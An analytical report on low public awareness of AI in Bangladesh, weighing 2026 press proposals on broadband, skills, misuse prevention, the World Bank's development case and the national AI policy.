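Most of the remedies proposed in the Bangladeshi press date from April to October 2026, so they were not responses to Gallup's finding, reported in November, that 64.2% did not know about AI. They concern internet access, the economy or misuse.

The bureau's 2024–25 survey led to a six-point agenda that puts affordable broadband first. The other points are closing the gender gap in phone ownership, making devices easier to obtain, encouraging more useful online activity, teaching digital skills and safety, and monitoring progress by district. The telecoms and IT minister, Faqir Mahbub Anam, took a similar position on 30 July, according to BSS's *Benefits of digital technology must reach every citizen* (2026).

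This agenda is the most relevant of the proposals to people who are offline, and it addresses the main barriers the GSMA identifies, but it isn't an AI programme. About four in ten internet users in the figures above did not know about AI, so many people who come online may remain unaware of it for some time.

Two Bangladeshi telecoms companies have also made AI cheaper. In 2026 they launched services that offer several AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from 71 taka (about 60 US cents) a month. The low price could attract nonusers who have heard of AI and want a better service than the free versions. The services don't help people without a suitable phone, though the advertising may make some internet users aware of AI for the first time.

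### Skills and local capability

Others argue that Bangladesh should aim for more than access. The Daily Star's *Build AI capability, not just digital access* (2026) reports that speakers at a roundtable in July 2026 urged the country to move beyond digitalisation and build an AI "ecosystem" based on people, skills and innovation. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Prepare our youth for the AI economy* (2026), also called for stronger AI skills and education. Dhaka Courier's *Bangladesh urged to build AI capacity, strengthen digital sovereignty* describes a discussion in the capital, perhaps the same event, where speakers wanted investment in AI talent, infrastructure and research.

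President Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir made a similar case on 5 November at the opening of the Bangladesh AI Business Summit. He said the country should apply AI and lead in inventing it instead of remaining only a user (The Bangladesh Today, *President calls for making Bangladesh capable of AI adoption, innovation*, 2026).

Wanting Bangladesh to be more than "merely a user" of AI is an odd starting point when only about one person in ten there has ever used it. The ambition isn't unreasonable, since a few thousand good engineers could build useful products even if most of the population remained unaware of AI. But training more programmers in Dhaka would hardly change Gallup's awareness figure. A programme for the general public would need different teachers, budgets and measures of success.

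The bureau's survey shows how basic the general training would have to be. Among computer users, 84.4% could copy and paste, but only 15.6% could transfer files or apps between devices. Computer users are only about a ninth of the population and probably have better digital skills than everyone else.

### Awareness as protection

Information minister Zahir Uddin Swapon also called for greater public awareness on 18 August, but his aim was to prevent harm from AI and other technology. According to BSS's *No alternative to awareness in preventing AI misuse* (2026), he said Bangladesh needed proper policies as well. He said that many professionals and young people had become too dependent on AI, and that their work had lost originality and integrity as a result. He also wanted policymakers to combine the expertise of IT specialists with the experience of ordinary people.

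Gallup's question measures a much more basic awareness of AI than Swapon had in mind. For example, a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT already counts as aware. Swapon's worry about dependence applies at most to the 10.1% who had used AI, and probably to a small part of them, but his worry about misinformation applies to everyone, including people who have never heard of AI.

A campaign against misuse would also need to go beyond the internet to reach the people who know least. Television is the obvious channel, but it would not reach about four in ten households. Schools, health workers and local officials could reach some of the others. None of the proposals in these press reports includes a programme for people who are offline.

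### The World Bank's case and its conditions

The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 makes the most detailed economic argument for AI. According to BSS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in era of weak growth* (2026), the bank believes AI could help poorer countries make a century's progress in about ten years.

The argument rests partly on the kinds of jobs people do. The bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The technology could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. Poorer countries would therefore get most of the gain with less than a third of the risk to jobs. These estimates cover what AI could do to existing jobs, and a country where few workers know about the tools will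 get less of the gain.

Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, says these countries can adapt small, cheap tools to bring better medical care, schooling, court services and farming advice to millions of people, without needing large models or big data centres. The bank recommends adopting available tools first, then adapting them to local conditions, and only later trying to develop advanced AI, whereas the President emphasises invention.

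The bank attaches conditions, including reliable power, internet access, skills, capable institutions and data in local languages. Bangladesh comes closest to meeting the condition on power. Electricity reaches 98.5% of households, though connected homes can still have power cuts. The country does less well on internet access, scoring 64.9 on the 2025 ICT Development Index, an international measure of digital access and use, against a global average of 78. Myanmar (69.7), Sri Lanka (71.4) and Bhutan (85.7) scored higher.

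Microsoft's estimate of AI use is slightly lower for Sri Lanka than for Bangladesh, even though Sri Lanka scores better on the index. If Microsoft's figure for Sri Lanka is roughly right, this is another reason to doubt that better connections alone will lead people to use AI.

The bank also warns that many AI pilot projects are under way without good evidence about which ones work. Awareness campaigns lack such evidence too. Bangladesh could test a campaign fairly cheaply by running it in some districts first and adding a question about AI to the bureau's quarterly survey. That survey already covers 61,632 households, whereas Gallup's sample is far too small to compare districts.

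### The national AI policy

The government published a national AI strategy in 2020 and a draft national AI policy in 2024. By July 2026, the debate had moved on to whether the country could carry out a policy, though the government may not have formally adopted a final version. Experts in Naya Diganta's *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি* (2026) said that the country didn't have the institutions or trained staff to do so, and that a shortage of powerful computers and the lack of a domestic cloud platform were holding back innovation.

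The shortages of staff and institutions matter more for public awareness than the shortage of computers. Bangladeshis can use foreign chatbots without a domestic cloud, but a national training programme needs people to run it. Naya Diganta also describes public anxiety about data security and the future of a large labour market. Since few people know about AI, those who are anxious are probably mostly the educated, urban minority who follow such debates.

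### Whether low awareness matters

Someone could accept Gallup's figures and still think that AI awareness should be a low priority. About 40% of adults can't read, and many families find the internet too expensive. A better school or a higher income would help them more than knowing what a chatbot is, and either might make them more aware of AI anyway.

Nurjahan Khan, an editorial assistant at the Daily Sun whose article IANS summarises, argues that Bangladesh can't build a trillion-dollar economy on weak education, widespread digital crime and environmental damage. She calls it absurd to give people with such low literacy access to powerful AI tools, and wants strict laws and restrictions for some groups before companies offer AI to the general public.

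Khan's argument about regulation is stronger than her argument about literacy. Her main example of harm is schoolboys who use AI to make sexualised images of girls. Those boys attend school and can operate the software, so literacy-based restrictions would probably not have stopped them. The restrictions would instead exclude people who might benefit from hearing a medicine label or a government form explained. Rules against making and sharing the images would address the harm more directly.

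People can also benefit from AI without knowing about it. If a clinic uses AI to read an X-ray correctly, the patient benefits whether or not anyone explains the software. Much of the World Bank's case depends on doctors, teachers and officials using AI on other people's behalf. On that view, training a few hundred thousand professionals would be more urgent than informing 78 million people.

The argument is weaker for harm, because people who don't know about AI can't protect themselves against it. IANS's *Bangladesh's digital dream overshadowed by escalating cyber abuse targeting women* (2026) describes how abusers use fake profiles and manipulated images to destroy women's reputations. Abusers can make such images with ordinary editing software, but AI lets them make convincing ones more quickly and easily. A woman can become a victim without owning a phone, and the damage depends partly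 on whether her relatives and neighbours believe the picture.

People can doubt a fake photograph without knowing what a language model is, but they need to know that someone can now make a realistic photograph of something that never happened. A campaign could explain this in a short television broadcast or a village meeting, at far less cost than putting everyone online. The campaign might not change many answers to Gallup's question, since a person can learn that pictures are easy to fake without hearing the term "AI".
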